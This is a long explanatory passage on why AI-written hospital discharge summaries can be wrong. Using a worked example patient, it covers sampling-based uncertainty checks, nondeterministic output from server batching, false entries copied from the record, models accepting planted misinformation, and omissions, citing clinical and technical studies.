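A summary produced by greedy decoding shows only the most probable word at each step. Mrs A's doctor would read "Metformin was restarted" without learning that the model had assigned "restarted" a probability of 0.53 and "held" 0.35.

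Randomly sampling several drafts can reveal this uncertainty. Out of ten drafts at T = 1, about five would contain "restarted", three or four "held", and one "continued". At most one of these can match the notes, so a doctor who sees the disagreement knows to check.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, describe a family of detection methods that work this way. The software generates several responses to the same prompt and calculates how far they agree. One such measure, semantic entropy, first groups the responses by meaning, so that "restarted" and "resumed" count as the same answer. In its simplest form it is

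H = −Σ f_c ln f_c

where f_c is the share of responses with meaning c. If all ten drafts agree, H is 0. If they split five, four and one, H is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three meanings.

The temperature has to be high enough for the drafts to differ. With the scores in Mrs A's example, the chance that five drafts all agree is about 5% at T = 1 and 13% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding produces the same draft every time, so disagreement between drafts can no longer serve as a warning. The exact setting may matter less once there is some variation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 made little difference to how well semantic entropy worked on clinical questions, except with DeepSeek-R1-70B, whose accuracy fell and whose uncertainty estimates became less reliable.

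The main drawback of generating several responses is the computation, which Gao and colleagues put at five to ten times that of a single response. Their method makes the process up to three times faster by reusing computation for openings that the responses share. Recording the token probabilities during one greedy run takes less computation, but Gao and colleagues point out that these probabilities also depend on grammar and common word choices. For example, "restarted" might have a low probability only because "resumed" would do equally well.

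Long summaries are harder to compare than short answers because drafts can include different details without contradicting one another. If a drug appears in three drafts out of ten, the model may be uncertain whether the patient took it, or the other seven drafts may have left it out as a minor detail. Software therefore has to separate contradictions from differences in what the drafts include. Contradictions are the more useful warning, but a detail missing from some drafts may point to an omission.

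Agreement among repeated samples is weak evidence that a claim is right. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that models made with high confidence, sampling each response ten times. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the samples repeated the same wrong name or item. At 0.7, the figure was still 68.4% for a Mistral model and 72.3% for a Qwen model, and fewer than 7.1% of the samples contained the correct answer. At 1.0, the wrong answer appeared less often, but the text became incoherent and no more accurate. The study selected confident errors, so these percentages don't apply to hallucinations in general.

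An invented restart of metformin could be an error of this kind. If the model gave "restarted" a probability of 0.95, there would be a 60% chance that all ten drafts contained it. A hospital could keep the greedy draft as the summary and use the extra drafts to mark doubtful sentences, but the discharging doctor would still have to check the unmarked sentences against Mrs A's notes.

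## Whether the same record gives the same summary

Even with greedy decoding, the same record can produce different summaries, because tiny rounding differences can change which word ranks first. Premise 4 of the argument for trusting Mrs A's summary is that the output never varies, so one test is enough. Engineers can make the output repeatable if they accept slower generation, but one test still wouldn't be enough.

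### Greedy, deterministic and correct

Greedy decoding only chooses among scores the model has already computed, whereas determinism depends on the whole system, including the computers that produce those scores. *Vosti* (2026) defines determinism strictly, requiring every run with the same model, set-up, prompt and random number generator state to produce scores identical to the last bit.

Software that draws tokens at random can still give the same text on every run, at any temperature, if the token scores don't change and it starts from the same seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of draws. If the scores change between runs, even greedy decoding can give different texts. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not the numerical differences that arise inside the server.

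Neither property makes a summary correct. A system that writes "Metformin was restarted" in 1,000 runs out of 1,000 is perfectly deterministic.

### From a rounding difference to a different word

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

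Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. In a small demonstration in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. For efficiency, a server groups requests into a batch and computes them together. In a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum for one request, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. Mrs A's scores can therefore depend on how many other summaries the server is producing at the time, although nothing from those patients' records enters her summary.

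Horace He and colleagues found that parallel processing does not fully explain why results vary, though the variation is commonly blamed on cores finishing in an unpredictable order. They repeated one large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also repeat its results. But a hospital controls only its own requests, and the load from other users varies.

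A rounding difference changes the text only where two candidates are almost tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions 50 times each alongside other prompts, using models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula accounts for this. If a token has probability p and its score changes by a small amount d, its probability changes by about

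p × (1 − p) × d

With d = 0.04, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.01, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.0004.

In the earlier example, "restarted" had a score of 2.0 and "held" had 1.6. A rounding difference of a few hundredths can't close that gap, so greedy decoding would write "restarted", the unsupported word, however busy the server was. If the scores were 1.81 and 1.80, rounding could reverse their order, which changing the temperature can't do.

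Once one word differs, the rest of the text can diverge completely, because each later token depends on the words before it. After "held", the summary may include a request for the family doctor to review the drug, whereas after "restarted" it may include an instruction for Mrs A to keep taking it. Longer texts have more places where a near-tie can occur, so a discharge summary is more likely to vary than a one-line answer.

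### One prompt run 1,000 times

He and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generated 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment didn't measure whether later differences introduced errors.

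The team then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical with these batch-invariant kernels. The model, prompt and temperature stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

Fixing the order makes the server slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds, and an earlier, less optimised version took 55 seconds. Other users' requests can slow down too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request for deterministic output forced its entire batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why people have mostly used deterministic generation for debugging and verification.

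That objection weakened in 2026. *CoRun* (2026) pads each computation to control its size, and it processed 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant methods in the same time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the delay further, taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

A hospital that buys such a guarantee should ask which variations it covers. *CoRun* covers changes in the other requests, a request's position in the batch and the order of arrival. A server can also vary in how it splits a long prompt, or in whether it reuses earlier computation for an opening that several prompts share. *Vosti* varied these as well as the batch size and found mismatched scores in the deterministic modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Hospital prompts are often long and begin with the same instructions,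 so they could well trigger both kinds of variation. Mismatched scores change the summary only when the top scores are nearly tied, but a supplier that has tested only different batch sizes can't rule out such a change.

### Clinical prompts on a busy server

Clinical prompts are affected too. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent clinical prompts to two small open models at temperature zero. They tested three prompts on each model, with and without a fixed seed, and ran each of these 12 combinations 20 times. When the server handled one request at a time, all 20 texts from each combination were identical.

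The team then repeated the test with one to three other requests running at the same time. Output now varied in four of the 12 cells, including two with a fixed seed. Fixing the seed couldn't prevent this because a seed controls only random draws, and greedy decoding makes none.

The variation was small, with at most three different texts in 20 runs, and it depended on the task. A prompt to read one laboratory value from a note always gave the same answer, while open-ended prompts about treatment and urgent care did not. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another clinical task at temperature zero. Reproducibility differed markedly between three models, but less so when the prescription was simple.

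In the urgent-care prompt, the three versions recommended the same action but attributed the patient's condition to different kinds of shock. That difference may not matter to someone deciding what to do in the next minute, but in a discharge summary it would be a different diagnosis.

Bellibatlu and colleagues mainly tested agents, which are models that act through other software, here by placing orders in a simulated record system. The agents attempted each of 50 tasks five times, with every input held fixed. The team used a temperature of 0.05 instead of zero because greedy decoding would have shown no variation on their server, which handled one request at a time. At 0.05, a word whose score is 0.4 below that of its only rival has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being chosen. If the gap is 0.05, the chance is 27%. Like rounding error, this low temperature therefore changes the output mostly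 where the top scores are nearly tied, but the experiment doesn't test greedy decoding itself.

Many tasks never led to an order, so the results cover only those that did in at least one run:

| | Qwen3, 4B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one order | 20 | 21 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 11 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 1 |
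| Drug, dose, test or value differed | 0 | 0 |

Although the last row is reassuring, a different address can matter as much as a different drug. When the researchers sent an identical order to both addresses, the record server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. At a temperature of 0.7, the clinical content changed too. Llama's orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any, and in 28 of those the code, value, drug or dose differed.

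These rates don't transfer to a hospital's summary tool. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter. The agents also had to write their own web requests, which often caused mistakes, and a later version of the benchmark removed this requirement. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading model might show none of this behaviour. The finding about shared servers is more general, because any model can be affected if its server groups requests without fixing the order of addition. Their server combined at most four requests at once, and Fu and colleagues found that the variation grows with batch size.

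### Changes in the record, the settings and the model

The output of hospital tools can vary far more than it did in these experiments. In the evaluation of Epic's inpatient summary tool described earlier, researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries. According to Yesil Science, only 32.7% of the pairs were identical in wording, and only 37.9% had the same meaning.

A hospital would have to check the decoding setting and whether the patient's record had changed between the two runs before attributing this to the model. Yesil Science reports neither. The record is a likely source of differences. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes the tool as analysing recent patient data, and new data arrive throughout a hospital stay.

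Record selection can also remove old entries as new ones arrive. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes an Epic chart summary tool that automatically selects recent notes, up to a limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes. Suppose Mrs A has exactly 30 short notes and a physiotherapist adds another. The oldest note may then drop out, and that may be the day 1 note about pausing her metformin. The summary could change even on a deterministic system, because the model would have received different notes.

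As in *HalluHard*, some models used in clinical studies had no adjustable temperature. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten models in *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* and had to leave o1 and GPT-5 at OpenAI's default temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of software that removes identifying details from clinical notes, used Claude Opus 4.8 through Amazon's Bedrock service. The model did not accept a temperature setting, and Bedrock had no seed setting either.

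That study attributes all the variation between its repeated trials to the provider's infrastructure. This is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran at temperature zero, but too strong a conclusion for Opus 4.8, because the provider may have been sampling tokens at random.

Sometimes a hospital can't find out which model version a commercial service uses or which settings it uses to generate text. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* evaluated one such service in a Japanese hospital, and the investigators had access to neither. If they repeated their audit a year later and got a different error rate, they couldn't tell whether the supplier had changed the model.

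Updating a model changes the numbers inside it, so an update can change the ranking of words at any temperature, including zero. New hardware or a new version of the serving software can also change the results. A provider may also withdraw a model. Lu and colleagues ran their comparison three times to measure its stability, but they could not repeat it for Grok-4 because access to that model had ended. In the clinics, they ran DeepSeek-R1 on the institution's own servers, which lets a hospital decide when its model changes.

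### If the output never varied

Suppose that a supplier removes every source of variation, so that Mrs A's notes always produce the same summary, letter for letter.

If the same record always gave the same summary, investigators could reproduce a faulty summary exactly and look for the cause. The hospital could also run a set of test records before and after each update, knowing that the update caused any difference. Without determinism, ordinary variation can look like a change in quality. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, ran the same configuration three times. One of GPT-5.4's scores was 75.6, then 81.3, then 78.5. A hospital that installed an update between the first two runs might have credited it with an improvement of almost six points.

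Other supposed benefits don't require determinism. If a doctor checks Mrs A's summary on Monday, the hospital can save that text and send it on Tuesday. It has no reason to generate the summary again unless her record changes, and then a doctor needs to check the new version.

A hospital also doesn't need determinism to estimate how often the summaries contain errors. It can generate one summary for each of 300 patients and have doctors check them. The share with errors is a fair estimate whether or not a second run would give the same texts. If the system is deterministic, running the same record again adds no evidence about accuracy, so five summaries for each of 60 patients are no more informative than one each.

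A test on one record also shows nothing certain about the next, because determinism only links identical inputs. Even the same facts in a different order are a different input. Suppose the hospital's software lists Mrs A's notes from oldest to newest, and an update reverses them. The probabilities below are invented:

| Order of the notes | "held" | "restarted" | Greedy output on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
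| Oldest first | 0.47 | 0.41 | Metformin was held. |
| Newest first | 0.40 | 0.48 | Metformin was restarted. |

The facts in the notes are the same in both versions, and the summary for each order is the same every time. A doctor who tested the oldest-first version 1,000 times would have found no error and had no warning of the error in the other version. Another patient's record differs from Mrs A's by much more than the order of its notes, so the hospital has to test many records to estimate the error rate. By the rule of three, even if the summaries for 300 patients contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

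A system can also be consistently wrong. In ten of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to record an observation, such as a blood pressure reading. At a temperature of 0.05, each model placed identical orders in all five runs of each of these tasks. Qwen passed all 50 runs and Llama failed all 50. At 0.7, Llama's orders varied in all ten tasks, but it passed 28% of the runs.

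## False statements already in the record

Premise 2 of the argument for trusting Mrs A's summary is that the data the hospital gives the model are true and complete. But the data often contain false statements. None of the three controls can remove a false entry from a patient's record, and a model that follows its instructions perfectly will repeat the error.

### How false statements get in

Copying is the best-measured cause of false statements in the record. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used Epic's logs, which show whether a clinician typed each character of a note, copied it or inserted it from a template. In one medical intensive care unit, the copied share of text in notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173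 of these notes with medication records, signed orders, imaging reports and other primary sources, and found 521 errors, about three per note. Of the 173 notes, 86% had at least one error.

Most of the errors (320) were omissions. The other 201, a little over one per note, were statements that the primary sources contradicted or that were out of date. One note included "holding quetiapine" (an antipsychotic), but the medication record showed that the patient was still receiving it. The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study can't show that typed text is more accurate.

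Problem and medication lists can become false when no one updates them. A patient recovers from a condition or stops taking a drug at home, but the entry stays until someone removes it. Grattan and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 25% of patients found errors in their own records.

Other errors begin with mishearing or haste. *Lost in transcription*, which assessed the documentation of surgical ward rounds, found incorrect entries in 4.2% of case notes and at least one wrongly documented plan for 11% of patients. It suggests causes including interruptions, parallel conversations and misunderstandings by the note-writer. Clinicians quoted in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* also described the risk of pasting text into the wrong patient's chart. Such an entry is hard to spot because it reads like any other note and was true of another patient.

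AI scribes, which write a note from a recorded consultation, add errors of their own. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial products. They used an AI model to list possible errors in the 565 resulting notes and discard those it rated unimportant, then had a panel of models try to refute each of the rest. After this check, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error, and the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, yet the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

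The 31.3% includes omissions, and it depends on how strictly the checkers judged. When Fox and colleagues relaxed the instruction for reviewing a sample of the proposed errors, the share counted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The 31.3% also describes drafts that no clinician had corrected. A clinician should correct a draft before signing it, but any errors the clinician misses become part of the record. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* points out that an unsupported addition is easy to miss because it can be plausible and sit inside otherwise acceptable text.

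### AI-written errors in later summaries

After a clinician signs a note containing an AI-written error, the next model receives the error as patient data. Liu and colleagues simulated this using a prompt that told models to write only from the notes. They took 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, which predates AI-written notes. In each record, a model rephrased one passage, then added to it, as an open possibility, a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. Another model wrote the hospital course twice, once from the record with the added diagnosis and once from the record without it.

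The main model included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases where the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1% where it rarely does, a difference that could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models whose ordinary summaries scored highest for accuracy repeated the most added diagnoses, so a hospital can't assume that a better model will solve the problem.

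Nearly all of the diagnoses that carried over remained "possible", as the prompt required. The summaries were faithful to the altered records, and the usual quality scores hardly changed. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the additions unsupported. Seven of those had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team chose half of the 24 cases because the diagnosis had carried over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reach the summary.

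A summary has to leave out most of the record, which probably explains why most of the added diagnoses disappeared. An allergy is less likely to disappear, because discharge summaries usually have a place for allergies.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted whole AI-written summaries into the records. When these made up a quarter of the text, the share of claims in the new hospital course that matched the doctor's version was 3.7 percentage points lower than when the same amount of copied human text was inserted. Having a model reword the copied text had almost no effect, so the difference came from the content of the AI-written summaries, not their style. The unmatched claims weren't necessarily false, since a doctor's version leaves out much that is true.

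Filing Mrs A's summary could reinforce the error about her allergy. Her record would then contain another signed document listing a penicillin allergy, and a person or program reading it later may count the two documents as separate evidence. The Imperial team removed existing discharge summaries before generating new ones, which prevents direct copying from them but would not exclude an AI-written progress note.

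AI-written text can also affect later models that are trained on it. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeatedly trained models on only the previous model's output. Over four rounds, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real clinical notes to 222 in the generated ones. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared completely from generated radiology reports. Developers are unlikely to train on AI-written text alone, and the team found that mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety.

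### Why a strict instruction doesn't help

"She is allergic to penicillin" satisfies all three controls. The statement comes from Mrs A's own notes, needs no outside source, and is probably the model's most likely wording given that entry.

Whether anything could expose a false entry depends on what would contradict it:

| False entry | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 73.8 °C | General medical knowledge |
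| "Holding quetiapine" while the patient still receives it | The medication record |
| Mrs A's penicillin allergy | The allergy clinic's letter, which the model doesn't receive |

No wording of the prompt would let the model correct the record of Mrs A's allergy, because nothing in its input casts doubt on that record. Adding the three-year-old letter to the input would help more than any instruction.

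Suppose her notes also recorded that she took amoxicillin last winter without a reaction. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a doctor who read both entries would question the allergy. The model probably has the knowledge to make the same connection, but the prompt used by Liu and colleagues forbids any interpretation that the notes do not already contain. A model that followed this prompt could list both facts but not point out that they conflict. A stricter instruction should therefore make correction less likely. This prediction is based only on what the prompt permits. None of the experiments described here gave a model the same false record with and without the strict instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

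### Models asked to find the false statement

In February 2026, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* publicised a *Lancet Digital Health* study of how often models accept false medical statements. Two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from the MIMIC database. One fabricated recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". The researchers also used health myths from social media and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians.

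*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports tests of 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models, although Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine and over a million prompts. In runs with the basic prompt, which asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, they still accepted the false statement nearly a third of the time overall. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media posts.

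Mount Sinai's researchers conclude that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the false claims differed in content as well as style. The social media myths included garlic used rectally, which is easier to reject than cold milk or advice to avoid citrus before a blood test. Models also did well on the physician-written scenarios, which would be unexpected if clinical style alone made them more likely to accept false claims.

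In a better test of wording, the team kept the claim the same and presented it with ten kinds of faulty argument. Adding that many people supported the claim cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because models have learned to associate such appeals with misinformation. Adding that a senior clinician had confirmed it raised acceptance, as did warning that ignoring it could have serious consequences. The effect of the senior clinician is worrying for summaries, since nearly every statement in a patient's record comes from a clinician.

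Larger models generally accepted fewer false statements. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Dennstädt describes GPT-4o as the most robust model because it accepted only 10.6% and was also good at recognising faulty arguments. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. A low acceptance rate is useful only if the model still accepts true statements.

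The study didn't test models on writing summaries. A summariser not told to look for errors would probably detect fewer of them, though it might leave some out for lack of space. Mahmud Omar, the study's first author, suggests using its dataset as a stress test. A hospital could run its own summary tool on the altered discharge notes and count how many false recommendations reach the summary.

Asking the model to be careful had a much larger effect in a follow-up with GPT-5 than it had with GPT-4o. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs by default, and in 7.67% with a prompt designed to reduce the problem. In the earlier experiment on false details, GPT-4o's rate was lower by default, at 53%, but higher with the prompt, at 23%.

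The 7.67% rate matches 23 failures in the earlier experiment's 300 cases. These rates don't come from the 500 emergency vignettes in the same paper, which the team used to test for demographic bias. One run of each vignette couldn't give 7.67%, because 38 failures would be 7.6% and 39 would be 7.8%.

The result shows that a model can fail to question a false statement it is able to detect unless the prompt includes a warning. General medical knowledge can expose an invented test such as "serum neurostatin", but a penicillin allergy is common and plausible, so the same warning probably wouldn't help in Mrs A's case. A warning might also make a model question real but rare tests, and the fall from 65% to 7.67% doesn't show how often that happens.

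### Repeat, flag or correct

People disagree about what a summariser should do with an entry that may be false. The argument for repeating it is that a summary reports what the record contains, which a reader can check. If the model altered that content, it would produce a claim the record doesn't support, even if the claim was right. Omitting a true entry can also do more harm than repeating a false one. If a model dropped Mrs A's allergy because it seemed doubtful, and the allergy was real, the next doctor could give her a drug that kills her.

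Yet the invented aspirin allergy shows that repeating an error isn't always the cautious choice. Participants in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* thought that human writers should verify past history before recording it again. A model that repeats whatever it receives records that history without verifying it, and does so faster than a human writer.

The argument for correcting the chart's errors in a summary is that a family doctor may act on the summary without opening the chart, and so needs its statements to be true. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists said that a summary should not repeat wrong information from its source. However, they were judging summaries of research, where a model can compare a claim with other publications. For a single patient, the notes may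 be the only evidence.

Even an obvious error can be hard to correct. Mrs A's impossible temperature of 73.8 °C might be a slip for 37.8, which is barely raised, or for 38.7, which is a fever. If a model silently chose the wrong one, readers would have no sign of the error. A model may also fail to act on what it knows. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models do not reliably resist flawed medical requests even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

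Flagging leaves the entry in place and tells the reader that something contradicts it. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes software that looks for conflicts between clinical notes and structured tables such as prescriptions, because checking them by hand takes too long. This software could catch a case like the quetiapine entry. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) compares what patients say with their records. It links each discrepancy to the specific entry and grades it by potential harm, so a hospital could show doctors only the serious conflicts. If there were too many flags, doctors would leave them unread, as they would the false alarms from strict grading.

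Flagging is the best of the three for a discharge summary, but it works only when the model receives both sides of the conflict, and Mrs A's notes contain only one. For entries like hers, the summary can at least show where the statement came from: "Penicillin allergy, carried forward from an earlier note, no reaction described." Epic already logs which text clinicians have copied, so software could supply that detail without relying on the model to infer it.

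The discharging doctor could then ask Mrs A about the allergy, learn about the clinic and find the letter. The doctor would need to correct the allergy entry in her record as well as the summary, or the next model to read her notes would repeat the error.

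## What the summary leaves out or puts in the wrong order

Premise 2 also requires the supplied data to be complete. They often aren't, and even a model that receives all the necessary data leaves some out. A summary can therefore mislead Mrs A's family doctor even if her notes support every statement in it. This would happen if the summary gave her two creatinine results but didn't mention metformin.

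### Why the three controls don't prevent omissions

An instruction to add nothing forbids statements that the notes don't support, but it doesn't forbid omissions, so a summary can comply and still leave out the patient's metformin. Removing outside sources from the prompt can't restore a note that the software never supplied.

Greedy decoding can repeat the same omission on every run, because it always picks the most probable next token, and that token may be the one that ends the summary. In an invented example, the model has just written the creatinine sentence and gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.45, "Metformin" 0.35, and all other tokens 0.20 combined. Greedy decoding would always end the summary there, without mentioning metformin. Random sampling would mention it in at least a third of drafts. If the first two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would always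 include it.

### Precision and recall

Two measures separate what a summary gets wrong from what it leaves out:

precision = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

recall = important facts in the summary / all important facts in the record

Suppose Mrs A's hospital doctor decides that the next clinician needs six facts: the pneumonia, the two creatinine results, the pause in metformin, the lack of any recorded restart, and the penicillin entry.

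| Draft | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with pneumonia. Creatinine was 2.1 on admission and 1.1 on day 4. Metformin was held on day 1 and later restarted. Allergic to penicillin. | 5/6 (83%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Admitted with pneumonia. Creatinine was 2.1 on admission and 1.1 on day 4. | 3/3 (100%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Admitted with pneumonia. | 1/1 (100%) | 1/6 (17%) |

The second draft is no safer than the first on the point that matters most, because a family doctor who reads either one believes that Mrs A is taking metformin. With the first draft, the doctor gets this from the summary, and with the second, from the practice's own list, which still includes the drug. A hospital that counted only unsupported claims would nevertheless prefer either of the short drafts to the first one.

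Hallucinations can fall while omissions stay about the same. When Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned their training examples, hallucinations fell and the number of missing key facts hardly changed. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4's emergency summaries contained hallucinations much less often than GPT-3.5's. Only 10% had an inaccuracy, compared with 36% for GPT-3.5, but 47% had an omission, compared with 50%. GPT-4's summaries were also about a third shorter.

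Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone first has to decide which facts are important. *CARE (2026)* describes software that marks possible hallucinations and omissions for review. On short consultation notes, its omission loss, a measure of the important material it missed, was 6.7% by one clinician's judgement and 21.0% by another's. On summaries of hospital stays, the figures were 9.9% and 9.7%. Each set had only 15 or 16 documents, so these figures are imprecise, but the consultation note results show how much a recall score can depend on who decides which facts are important.

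### How often summaries leave something out

Studies that count both kinds of error usually find more omissions than hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% in the consultation notes they checked, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The two percentages may have different denominators. An omitted sentence isn't in the note, so it is natural to count omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, so if omissions were counted this way, the difference in absolute numbers would be even larger.

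Omissions and hallucinations were closer in frequency in the emergency summaries, with omissions in 47% of GPT-4's and hallucinations in 42%. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur, followed by imaging results. One summary didn't mention a concern about a Tylenol overdose. On the study's harm scale of 0 to 7, omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. The model had received these facts in a single note, typically about 800 words long, which fitted easily into the prompt.

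Omissions are also the most common error in notes from AI scribes. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five products and graded the notes against lists of key facts that two clinical experts wrote. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and 76.3% of these errors were omissions. The one free product missed or got wrong 46% of the facts, compared with 17% to 23% for the four commercial ones.

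The products often missed different facts. Only 4.3% of the facts were missing or wrong in all five notes, and 35.8% were correct in all five. The remaining 60% were correct in at least one note but not in all of them, so few of the omissions can be due to facts that were too hard to capture. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

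A list of expected facts works well for finding omissions, but it can miss invented statements about anything not on the list. The 76.3% may therefore be too high. Fox and colleagues cite other scribe studies in which omissions made up 71% and 86.3% of errors. They also cite a pilot in which physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The physicians had no list, so they could report only the omissions they remembered or noticed.

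*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl et al., 2026) provides the chart-summary evidence closest to daily practice. Ten physicians gave written, mostly positive feedback on 147 summaries from Epic's tool. By the count in *OmitEHR* (2026), they flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. These counts aren't error rates, because nobody compared every summary with the whole chart, and a physician who doesn't know a patient well may miss an omission.

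A newer model than GPT-4 still left out details. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used drafts from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epocrates, apparently reporting on the same pilot, names missing details as the main remaining concern, but physicians judged 88 of 100 summaries to have no potential for harm.

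*Evaluating hospital course summarization* compared physicians' accounts of hospital stays with those written by a model built into the record system. The model's accounts needed less editing but contained more confabulations (invented content). They were also at least as complete as the physicians' accounts, though the physicians worked under artificial time limits, which may have made theirs less complete than usual. A hospital's choice between the two could therefore depend on whether it measured only hallucinations or only completeness.

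### What never reaches the model

Facts can be lost before the model writes or while it writes. If 80% of the important facts reach the prompt and the model includes 80% of those, the summary contains 64% of all the important facts (0.8 × 0.8). A study that compares the summary only with the prompt will report a recall of 80%.

Some facts are missing from the data the model receives, and no prompt can recover them. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 3 model wrote summaries for 25 patients who had pancreatic surgery in Heidelberg. It worked from structured data, mostly short coded entries, instead of the original notes. These data covered only 54% of the text, measured in characters, in the main narrative sections of ten of the doctors' own summaries. That measure is rough because it counts wording as well as facts.

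The Heidelberg team also gave the model only laboratory results outside the normal range. This keeps the prompt short, but it can remove a result needed to interpret another. If Mrs A's laboratory counts a creatinine of 1.1 as normal, the model would receive only the 2.1 from day 1, and a summary faithful to that input would suggest that her kidneys never recovered.

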